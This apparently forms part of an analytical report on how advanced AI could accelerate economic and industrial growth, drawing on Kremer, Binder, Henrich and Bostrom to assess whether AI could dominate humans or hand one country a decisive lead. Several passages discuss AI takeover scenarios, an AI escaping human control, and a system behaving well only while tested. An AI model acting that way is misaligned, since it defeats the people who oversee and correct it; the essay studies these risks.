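Suppose 90 of the toy economy's 100 machines can only make steel and 10 can only build machines. The economy then produces just 10 new machines in the first year. If all the new machines also build machines, the total rises from 100 to 110, 130, 170 and then 250 in successive years, so the first doubling takes more than three years instead of 1.7.

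The second part of Binder's series finds the same pattern in the American data. Machinery output can double within months because so little of the economy now produces machinery. Energy output, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size, takes at least two years to double, even if consumption stays at its current level and everything else goes into growth. With realistic delays and saving, it takes four or five years, and the next doubling takes about half as long.

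This evidence is much better than an analogy with flies, because factories already use every recipe in the tables. The main uncertainty is whether AI and robots will be able to do the work at all. A forum post sharing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), rightly notes that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

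### When automation ends steady growth

Rich economies have grown at a roughly constant rate since the Industrial Revolution. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models of when automation would end this pattern, but doesn't estimate how likely any outcome is.

In these models, machines and workers currently complement each other, so long-run growth depends on technology that makes workers more productive, at about 2 per cent a year. If machines can fully replace workers, output becomes

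Y = A·K + B·L,

where K is the number of machines, L the fixed number of workers and B what each worker produces. Since machines now build machines, A is the number that one machine can build in a year. With A constant, growth is exponential and could be very fast. If technology also raises A, growth keeps accelerating, so that robots might double in one year and triple in the next.

Binder's one-year doubling assumes that A stays constant. The growth rate would make a huge jump and then stay at its new level.

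Trammell and Korinek find that if land and other fixed resources always earn 5 per cent of income, long-run growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress (1/0.05). Progress of 1 per cent a year would therefore make output grow by 20 per cent a year and double in a little under four years. Without technological progress, growth would eventually stop, so Binder's yearly doubling with frozen technology could not go on indefinitely. His calculation is consistent with this because it covers only the first few doublings.

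The Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, it plausibly took off because new technology let producers do without land, which had been the main constraint on output. AI might let them do without labour in the same way, but it is hard to tell from current data how close that is.

### Energy, minerals and land

Binder finds that oil would run short first. By his estimate, building a second economy the size of today's would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the about 1,500 billion barrels still recoverable. An economy five times as large could not run on oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, lowers the growth rate in the second row of his table from 0.79 to 0.45.

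In the fourth part of his series, Binder examines how much solar power could improve. With today's technology, the solar industry would need about 1.6 years of its own output to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use, far longer than any other industry he lists. Most of the material in a panel is there to make it last for decades. Panels designed to last one year, in a system with storage and long power lines, might take about ten days to generate the energy used to make them. After accounting for factories, construction time and transport, he finds that such a system could double in ten days to a month.

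That design relies on a type of solar cell that no one yet makes on a large scale. It also covers only energy, and Binder accepts that complicated products such as robots and chips might take longer to multiply.

Minerals are a weaker limit. Copper mines must dig up more rock for each tonne of metal as the best ores run out, and Binder estimates that copper mining in an economy ten times as large would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

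Land seems to me a more serious limit than Davidson and Hadshar or Binder suggest. Covering all the land on Earth with the solar panels in Binder's design would supply about 330 times the power the world now uses. An economy that doubled every year would need that much in less than nine years. If people allowed panels on only 5 per cent of the land, the limit would be about 17 times present use, or four doublings. More efficient machines and panels at sea could allow more growth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the ceiling for solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures.

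The land limit also lowers the top speed of growth. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that humanoid robots could increase a billionfold before energy ran out, and that learning on that scale would bring the doubling time below a day. But they start from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, whereas the mines and power stations that must grow with them are already enormous. If the whole industrial system can grow only 330-fold and costs halve with every three doublings, a one-year doubling time would fall to about seven or eight weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower learning in other kinds of equipment could slow the growth in robot numbers.

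### Construction time, regulation and demand

Most factories take one or two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could match or beat that. Even a two-year delay before each new building could be used would raise the doubling time in the second row of his table only from about 11 months to 17. However, his construction times start when work begins on the site, so they exclude the wait for permission to build.

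In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder agrees that regulation will slow the process but doubts that it can stop it. If one American state bans the robots, he argues, the factories will go to another state, and if the United States gives them up, China can gain a far larger industrial base. This is a good argument that somebody will eventually allow such growth, but a weaker one that the country with the best AI will do so. Davidson and colleagues point out that when growth depends on factories as well as chips and software, countries such as China and the Gulf states may play a larger part because they combine a strong industrial base with looser regulation.

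Lack of demand could also slow growth. Binder replies that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But an economy that doubled every year would grow tenfold in just over three years, so it would soon meet that demand. After that, fast growth would continue only if owners wanted more machines for their own sake or to gain an advantage over rivals. Binder expects competition to provide that motive. He calculates that the economy would double every 20 months even if people consumed half of all output.

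Some tasks might still need people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect a milder growth explosion because of such weak links. Binder answers that if people had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This assumes that most people can learn the remaining task. If it required a rare skill, such as repairing chip-making equipment, labour would run short much sooner.

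### Robots and construction so far

The number of robots in the world last took six years to double, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Their first estimate for autonomous factories is a doubling time of about one year. The slower pace of today's robots does not refute this forecast, because people still build and operate them, but it shows that the loop in which robots build more robots has not started. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each had periods of doubling about every two years, so industry can expand quickly when demand is strong.

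Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. His own model passes 20 million robots about four years after full automation begins.

The fastest large construction boom in 2026 is in data centres. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. Spending can therefore double in a year, although finished buildings with a power supply take longer.

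However, the boom is not an early industrial explosion, because data centres do not build other data centres. The electricians, concrete and generators come from the rest of the economy, and one industry can grow this way only while it is small enough to draw on the others. The money may also run out, since Wachter and Wachter warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match their spending. Electricity would remain a constraint even with robots, because power generation is one of the slowest industries to expand in Binder's model.

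### If technology speeds up but production does not

AI might transform research long before robots can run a factory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts an intelligence explosion and faster science, but economic growth far below what believers in explosive growth expect. Trammell and Korinek also find that automating research alone might not raise growth dramatically, whereas automating production would.

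In that world, laboratories would produce far more designs than factories could build, because the designs would need the same workers, machine tools and electricity. Firms might still get some of the one-off gain from AI-directed workers. Research that needs large new instruments would also slow down, because those instruments have to be built too.

If machines could expand physical production only slowly, power would come mostly from things that need little production, such as software and small numbers of very advanced weapons. Countries with large existing industries would matter more, since an AI company with a brilliant design would have to bargain with whoever could manufacture it.

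Ordinary people would also keep more influence if their physical work were still needed, because they could refuse to do it. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and full automation would remove that need. An AI system that had escaped human control would also depend on people to keep its power stations running and repair its computers.

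## Humanity's own rise as a comparison

Two hundred thousand years ago, humans were a rare African ape that lived by hunting and gathering. Today the survival of most other large animals depends on what people decide. Writers on AI draw two comparisons from this history, either of which could be right without the other. The first is about speed. Human progress has accelerated, perhaps because growing populations had more ideas, and these writers ask whether millions of AI workers could make it accelerate again. The second is about dominance. They ask whether machines more intelligent than humans could gain the kind of power over people that people have over other animals.

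### More people, more ideas

The human population grew extremely slowly for most of history, but it grew faster as it got larger. The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gathered estimates going back a million years, including these:

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 230,000 years |
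| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,200 years |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 210 years |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 years |

Kremer found that the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. In his data, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. Animal populations, by contrast, usually grow more slowly as their numbers rise and food runs short.

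His explanation combines two older ideas. Thomas Malthus argued that a given level of technology can feed only so many people. When farmers invent better methods, the population rises until income per person is back where it was. The other idea is that any number of people can use the same invention. A better plough design helps a million farmers as easily as ten. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions for everyone to use.

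In Kremer's simplest model, with the amount of land fixed, output is

Y = A · p^α,

where A is the level of technology and p is the population. The exponent α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is therefore A · p^(α−1). If the population always adjusts until this income is back at its old level, p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer suggests that 1 − α, the share of income that goes to land, might be about a third, in which case a doubling of technology would support eight times as many people.

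He then assumes that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of potential inventors:

(1/A) · dA/dt = g · p

Here g is each person's research productivity. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology,

(1/p) · dp/dt = g · p / (1−α).

Each doubling of the population then takes half as long as the last. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity in a finite time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to past population and concluded, presumably as a joke, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion and grows by less than 1 per cent a year.

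Kremer's fuller model explains why the acceleration stopped. Technology eventually began to improve faster than the population could grow, so income per person rose. Higher incomes had led to more surviving children in poor societies, but parents in rich societies have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and they invest more in each child's education. As a result, the extra output from better technology no longer increased the population.

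Comparing modern countries cannot test the model, because they borrow one another's inventions. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich mostly through technology invented elsewhere. He therefore looked for places that could not borrow. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that the chance of getting this order would be 1 in 120 if size had no influence.

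Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in other ways, such as the plants and animals that people could domesticate. When Kremer chooses g to fit the Old World, the model predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, whereas he estimates that the actual density was 0.36.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little support for the claim that population and output followed one accelerating curve for ten thousand years. On that view, the steady growth of the past century looks like an interruption. Most figures for the period before modern records are extremely unreliable. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel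 thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend does.

The apparent acceleration in Kremer's population table depends on the estimate for AD 1. In the table, population grew by about 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by about 0.061 per cent a year over the next 1,500 years. If the population in AD 1 had been 50 per cent larger, at 255 million instead of 170 million, growth would have slowed from about 0.042 to 0.034 per cent a year.

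Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if its parameters come from recent data. The estimates that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the modern United States, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, illustrate the problem. If a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people, p is proportional to A³, and technology grows at a rate proportional to

p^0.75 / A^2.4 = A^(2.25 − 2.4) = A^(−0.15).

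The exponent is slightly negative, so growth would gradually slow down even if people still had more children whenever output rose.

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he argued that the alternative, in which the growth rate is constant within each of three eras and jumps between them, fits badly after 1500, when the data are best and the growth rate kept rising. He said it should fit better because it has more adjustable numbers.

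David Roodman, who modelled long-run growth for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, objected that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. He writes the economy's growth rate as s · y^B, where y is the economy's size and s is a constant. Kremer's pattern is B = 1, but any B above 0 gives accelerating growth that would eventually reach infinity. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. Even so, the economy of 1820 was somewhat larger than his model would predict, and he accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, possibly all of them in the past.

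Even if past growth came in jumps, it could accelerate again. Hanson (2000) treats history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the one before. According to Roodman, Hanson extrapolated from the earlier jumps to a future economy that doubles in days or weeks. But there have been only two or three such jumps, far too few to predict the size of the next one, let alone its date. The long record still gives a reason to doubt that growth of about 2 per cent a year will continue indefinitely, because that expectation is based on two centuries that were themselves a sharp break with the past.

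### What AI labour would restore

In Kremer's loop, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. Falling birth rates broke the link between output and population. AI workers could restore the loop, because a richer company or country can buy more chips to run them on.

The loop would also gain a second link, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI workers, as in the growth model that Ord describes. Human history has no equivalent, since a better plough fed more people but did not directly increase the number of farmers.

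The new loop could also run much faster. Even when it was growing fastest, in the 1960s, the human population needed more than thirty years to double, and a child needs about two decades of care and schooling before joining a research team. A copy of a trained AI system can start work as soon as a chip is free to run it.

Human history makes it plausible that more minds produce more ideas, and that growth accelerates when new ideas lead to more minds. It is weaker evidence for any particular speed. Estimates of the population in 10,000 BC can't settle whether AI progress would accelerate, because that depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is reflected in the value of r in the growth equation for AI.

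### How far human dominance goes

People and their domesticated mammals now far outweigh wild mammals, which is one measure of human dominance over other species. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025), in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, estimate that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals on land and at sea have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, where the study originated, and make up about 5 per cent of all mammals by weight.

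The decline began long before 1850. Our World in Data estimates it at roughly 85 per cent over the past 100,000 years, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* stresses that estimates for the distant past are very uncertain.

*Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) compares the weight of everything people have built and still use with the weight of all living things, leaving out water. In 1900, human-made objects weighed about 3 per cent as much as all life. Their weight has since doubled about every twenty years, and it overtook that of living things around 2020, give or take six years. Most of it is concrete and gravel. If the water in living things is included, the crossover comes around 2037. Elhacham and colleagues also estimate that people have roughly halved the mass of the world's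 plants since farming began, although humans make up only about 0.01 per cent of living matter.

A species' total weight is only an indirect sign of its power. Domesticated mammals together weigh about five times as much as they did in 1850, yet cattle have no control over what happens to them. The figures are better evidence of whose decisions shape the planet. Human influence still has limits, since people have eliminated very few of the insects and microbes that make them ill.

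### From gorillas to a second species

Three steps lead from this history to a warning about AI:

1. Humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger and faster.
2. AI could become much more intelligent than humans.
3. AI could therefore gain a position over humans like the one humans have over other species.

Nick Bostrom writes at the start of *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem and asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and independence in a world with much more intelligent machines.

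The comparison is useful partly because it doesn't depend on hatred. Few people wish gorillas any harm, but gorillas lose their forests because people want the land for farms and mines, and the gorillas can't stop them.

However, the three steps only show that AI could gain such a position. Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) adds the assumptions needed to conclude that it would. His "second species" argument, in which humanity becomes only the second most powerful species on Earth, assumes that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, that these systems will pursue large-scale goals on their own, and that their goals will conflict with human ones. The comparison with gorillas does not help to answer whether AI would seek power in this way.

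The comparison can also apply between groups of people. If superintelligent systems reliably obeyed a small group, the rest of humanity could end up in the gorillas' position relative to that group. This version still assumes that intelligence gives power, but not that AI has goals of its own.

### Is intelligence the reason?

People with brains like ours were not powerful for most of their existence. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that technology improved extremely slowly for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. Some researchers think the modern brain is only 40,000 years old, but even then, tens of thousands of years passed with very little progress. Farming, metalworking, writing and cities all appeared in the last 10,000 years or so. A change in individual intelligence is unlikely to explain most of this acceleration.

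The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes humanity's rise to cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that people learn from one another and add to over generations. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes what happens to intelligent people who lack the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in central Australia, in a place where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They learned from the Yandruwandha to eat nardoo, a fern, but did not follow the local methods of preparing it, which remove a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They grew weaker while eating large meals of it, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

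People didn't have to understand the chemistry of nardoo to prepare it properly, because earlier generations had tried different methods and kept the ones that worked. Henrich thinks most human power comes from collections of such knowledge that no one could have invented alone.

An experiment by Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2007, supports part of this view. They gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. In tests of space, quantity and causality, the children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. In social tests, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out what someone was trying to do, the children scored about 74 per cent and the apes between 33 and 36 per cent.

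The result suggests that small children do not start with a general advantage in reasoning. They are far better at learning from others, and school, language and tools account for much of the advantage that humans develop later. But Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair, because the children were tested by their own species and had their parents with them, while the apes were tested by humans. The children's age also matters, because an adult human would do far better than any chimpanzee on the physical tests, and culture may not explain all of that improvement.

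The experiment is also consistent with intelligence playing a role, since learning well from others is itself a mental ability. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned very little of human culture. Culture can therefore explain why modern people are more powerful than their ancestors, but explaining why humans have such a culture and chimpanzees don't still requires a difference between their minds.

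### Tasmania and the Neanderthals

If power comes from accumulated culture, a group that becomes too small might lose some of it. Tasmania is the standard example. Kremer reports that the rising sea isolated the Tasmanians, who numbered a few thousand by 1500 and lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, all of which mainland Australians had. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped.

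In 2004 Henrich proposed a model of how this could happen. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results vary by an amount β, and occasionally one of them does better than the model. In a group of N learners, the change in average skill from one generation to the next is

−α + β · (0.577 + ln N).

A larger group is more likely to include somebody who improves on the best existing technique. If α is nine times β, skill grows only when the group has more than about 4,500 people. In smaller groups, each generation is on average a little less skilled than the last.

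Other researchers dispute both the facts and the explanation. The ethnobotanist Beth Gott argued in 2002 that historical reports do not support the claim, repeated by Kremer and many others, that Tasmanians had lost the ability to make fire. Dwight Read replied to Henrich in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on climate and food supply than on group size, so the Tasmanians may simply have had tools that suited their island. Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded in 2016 that evidence from other societies does not support a general link between population and complex technology. Kremer himself mentions that the Tasmanians probably invented a simple boat while they were supposedly losing skills.

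Laboratory evidence for the mechanism is somewhat better. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people learn to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. The larger groups were better at keeping the complicated net design from deteriorating. A short computer game is very different from thousands of years on an island, but the experiment shows that being in a larger group can help people preserve a skill.

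Neanderthals are a further reason to doubt that a large brain is enough. Their brains were at least as large as ours on average, but they disappeared about 40,000 years ago as modern humans spread through Europe and Asia. Genetic evidence indicates that they lived in small, scattered groups, which might have limited their culture. However, a brain's size is a poor guide to its organisation. Researchers also consider climate, disease and the number of arriving modern humans as possible causes of the disappearance. The two groups also had children together, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have a little Neanderthal DNA.

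This evidence weakens the premise that humans dominate because each human is highly intelligent. A more accurate premise would be that humans became dominant because they were intelligent enough to build up a shared culture and had the numbers and time to do it. This premise explains both the Burke and Wills example and the gorilla example.

### Machines that have both

This correction weakens the picture of one brilliant AI that outwits the world, because without practical knowledge it would be in the same position as Burke and Wills. But developers train AI systems on what people have written, so the systems start with a large part of human culture and would not need 200,000 years to build it up.

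AI systems could also be better than humans at adding to accumulated knowledge. Ngo's reasons why AI could far surpass humans include the ease of copying AI systems and their ability to learn from one another. A surgeon who retires takes most of her skill with her, and her students spend years acquiring part of it. An AI system with the same skill could run in a million identical copies, and a solution one copy found could reach the others within hours.

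In Henrich's model, exact copying means that α is zero. Skill then grows in a group of any size, and a small population no longer risks losing what it knows. But β could fall as well. If a million identical copies approach a problem in the same way, they will make the same mistakes and learn little more than one copy would. Their owners would have to give them different instructions, information or training to benefit from large numbers. The group also needs a way to recognise its best attempt, which is easy when the attempts are computer programs with a clear test and hard when they are political strategies.

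When one copy of an AI system learns something while working on a task, the other copies benefit only if it records the lesson where they can use it or if developers include it in later training. Written notes can leave out the same details that people find hard to put into words.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of cooperation rather than from better individual brains. In their account, primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts, for example, did not understand the economy that the accounts made possible.

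Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside AI systems. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In an earlier study of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, this reasoning often read like a debate between several people who questioned and corrected one another. Experiments that strengthened this style of reasoning showed that it contributed to the models' accuracy on hard problems. AI agents can also split into copies, divide a task among themselves and combine the results. They therefore expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and they call the idea of a single godlike machine almost certainly wrong.

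Evans and colleagues' account of the past fits Kremer's and Henrich's evidence well, but their reassuring conclusions do not follow from it. A superintelligence can be a group of systems, so a society of AI agents could exceed human abilities just as a single machine could. One company could also own every copy in a society of a million agents, and the agents' debates with one another would place no check on the company. Evans and colleagues write that humans remain in the loop and propose that AI systems in different branches of government check one another. That is a sensible design for institutions, but someone has to choose it and keep to it when doing so takes time and money.

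### Where the comparison with gorillas breaks down

People have forms of control over AI that gorillas never had over humans. They build the systems, an advantage Bostrom himself mentions. They also choose what the systems learn and test them under controlled conditions before release. A company can change a system when it misbehaves, or cut off the electricity it needs to run.

This is the most important difference, but it may shrink. In the argument for an intelligence explosion, AI takes over the design of its successors, and in the argument for an industrial explosion, machines build and run the power stations. If people also hand over testing, they will have given up all the advantages that gorillas never had. Each step of a gradual handover could seem reasonable, because the machines would be cheaper and better at the work.

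Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans invented contraception, and birth rates fell as people grew richer. Some AI researchers take this as a warning that training can produce a mind whose aims differ from what the training rewarded. The comparison is imperfect because nobody was watching human evolution or could have corrected it, whereas AI developers can look for unwanted behaviour and retrain a system long before that behaviour matters. This depends on their noticing the problem, so a system that behaves well only during tests would be hard to correct.

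Another objection is that if intelligence gave people power within human society, the best mathematicians would run the world. Political power depends on loyalty, money, reputation, ambition and luck. A 2017 study of Swedish politicians by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues used test scores from military service and found that members of parliament were well above average in cognitive ability but below doctors, who had less political power.

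The objection is good evidence that a modest advantage in intelligence gives little power by itself. It is weaker evidence about a very large advantage, because the gap between a mathematician and a president is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a gorilla. The mathematician is also only one person, with limited working hours, and needs the cooperation of others who may refuse. A million AI copies could do much of the work of an organisation without recruiting anyone. They would still need access to money, machines and networks, which a person or a government would have to grant or fail to prevent.

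Humans also have defences that gorillas lacked. They can foresee the danger, make laws about it, cooperate across countries and use their own AI systems to monitor others. The conquest of one human society by another may be a closer precedent, since both sides could plan, bargain and learn.

### The version that survives

More intelligent beings do not automatically rule less intelligent ones. Human brains existed for a very long time before humans dominated much, and the cleverest humans do not dominate the rest. A single system that reasoned better than people would therefore not be guaranteed to gain power.

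Humans became dominant by combining intelligence with accumulated, shared knowledge. AI systems could have more of both, and they could copy skills and increase their numbers far faster than people can. If they could also act in the world without depending on people, they could gain enough power to decide what happens to humans, even without being hostile. If a few people kept control of these systems, those people could gain the same power over everyone else.

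This version of the comparison describes what could happen, and it depends on the scale and independence of AI systems as much as on their intelligence. Ten thousand brilliant systems that people can switch off and that need human workers to keep running are in a very different position from humans among gorillas. People also have the chance to decide how much control to hand over, and to whom, which gorillas never had.

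## When a lead over rivals becomes decisive

Under Premise 5, one actor gets the gains from advanced AI first and can then keep its lead. Most leads don't last, because companies overtake one another and countries copy each other's inventions, so anyone defending the premise has to explain why a lead in AI might last.

Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns ability, so a country could have such an advantage and never use it. A rough test is whether all the actor's rivals could still stop it if they knew of the danger and acted together.

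Lesser advantages are not decisive. A company may have the best AI model, but a rival may release a better one next month. A monopoly is not enough either. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, yet it complies when the Dutch government forbids it to sell them to China. Military superiority in one field can also be insufficient. American aircraft controlled the sky over Afghanistan for twenty years, but the Taliban still retook the country in 2021.

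### How acceleration widens a lead

As an illustration, take two companies on exactly the same path, one of them four months behind the other. Software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the starting pace in the worked example by Chan and colleagues. The leader's software is then

2^(4/4.5) ≈ 1.9

times as efficient as its rival's. If progress runs ten times faster throughout those four months, the leader fits 40 months of ordinary progress into them, and the gap becomes

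2^(40/4.5) ≈ 470.

The rival is four months behind in both cases. If the leader's software could run 20 million AI researchers on a given set of chips, the rival's could run about 11 million on the same chips in the slow case and about 42,000 in the fast case.

The larger figure is too high because it assumes that progress is ten times as fast from the first day. In the worked example, progress takes about 17 months to reach that pace. By then the leader has completed nine doublings and a rival four months behind has completed about four and a half, so the gap between them is a factor of 20 to 25.

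These numbers also don't account for leaks. A rival that learns which method worked can skip the failed attempts. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Theft would close the gap faster still, because a trained model is a file. A rival that copied it would have the leader's software the same day, though it would still need chips to run it.

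Saturation would make the lead temporary. Once the leader's software approached its limits, the rival would keep improving and, if it stayed on the same path, reach the same point four months later. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use it before then to gain something longer-lasting, such as more chips or access to its rivals' computers.

A lead in efficiency also does not give an equal lead in power. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, 30 times as many researchers make AI research only 2.8 times as fast. By the same formula, 470 times as many would make it about 6.5 times as fast. The leader's researchers could design better drones, but they could not build 470 times as many.

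### The slower route through industry

A lead in production could build up over years without any sudden jump. Imagine a country that produces a quarter of the world's output and doubles its own output every year, as a fully automated economy might, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent:

| Years | Leading country (world at start = 100) | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
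| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 1 | 50 | 77 | 39% |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| 3 | 200 | 82 | 71% |
| 4 | 400 | 84 | 83% |
| 5 | 800 | 87 | 90% |

This illustration also favours the leader. It starts with an industry already able to double every year, whereas Binder estimates that the first doubling of a real economy would take four or five years. It also assumes that the others do nothing for five years. If after two years they too started doubling every year, the leader's share would stop rising at 56 per cent, because economies that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes.

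Even a short head start could matter militarily. Binder points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, and that military power still rests on industrial capacity. Robots could also make up for a small population, so a small country with automated industry might field more firepower than a much larger country without it.

In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague William MacAskill suggest a bolder estimate, that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Output has recently taken roughly that long to double. But output also depends on population, so a country with twice its neighbour's population can produce twice as much with the same technology. The estimate works better for a country that has doubled its output through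 new technology.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson asks whether a country could reach a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. His argument depends on hyperbolic growth, the pattern in Kremer's population model. He uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k·Y, so the larger economy always grows faster. With k at 1, let two countries start with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4. By t = 1.5 they have reached 6 and 1, and the larger country's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. By t = 1.65 it is 98 per cent. Physical limits would have to end this kind of growth soon afterwards.

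Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks the leading AI country might gain a decisive lead. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70 per cent. (The US share is already 25 per cent, so it cannot rise eightfold. But if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 25:75 to 200:75, giving the United States 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

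No country makes everything it needs, so leaving the trading system would shrink the leading country's economy. Davidson replies that its trading partners would suffer as well. If every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its share of world output, and it could use the threat of leaving to get a favourable deal. It could also withdraw gradually, and if its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

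He finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Other countries can copy discoveries that the leader has to make for itself. AI would supply the thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so competing American AI companies would sell their services abroad. AI might then direct German workers in German factories to build the first advanced robots, which would build the next ones there too. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that enriched its own companies, stop spies and hackers, and keep foreign engineers from taking products apart.

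A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to fall sharply once AI systems do the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spies could join the team. This is a good point about spies, but it is less convincing about products, which customers can still examine. It also assumes that the company can keep its AI systems from leaking secrets.

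Members of a winning bloc might also hesitate for fear of being excluded later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong national government could overcome this fear. He concludes that one country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the spread of technology, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is a bloc of democracies that restricts exports to authoritarian states.

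Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country held 90 per cent of world output when collecting the rest became possible, it might claim 90 per cent of that energy and keep its lead even after its rivals matched its technology.

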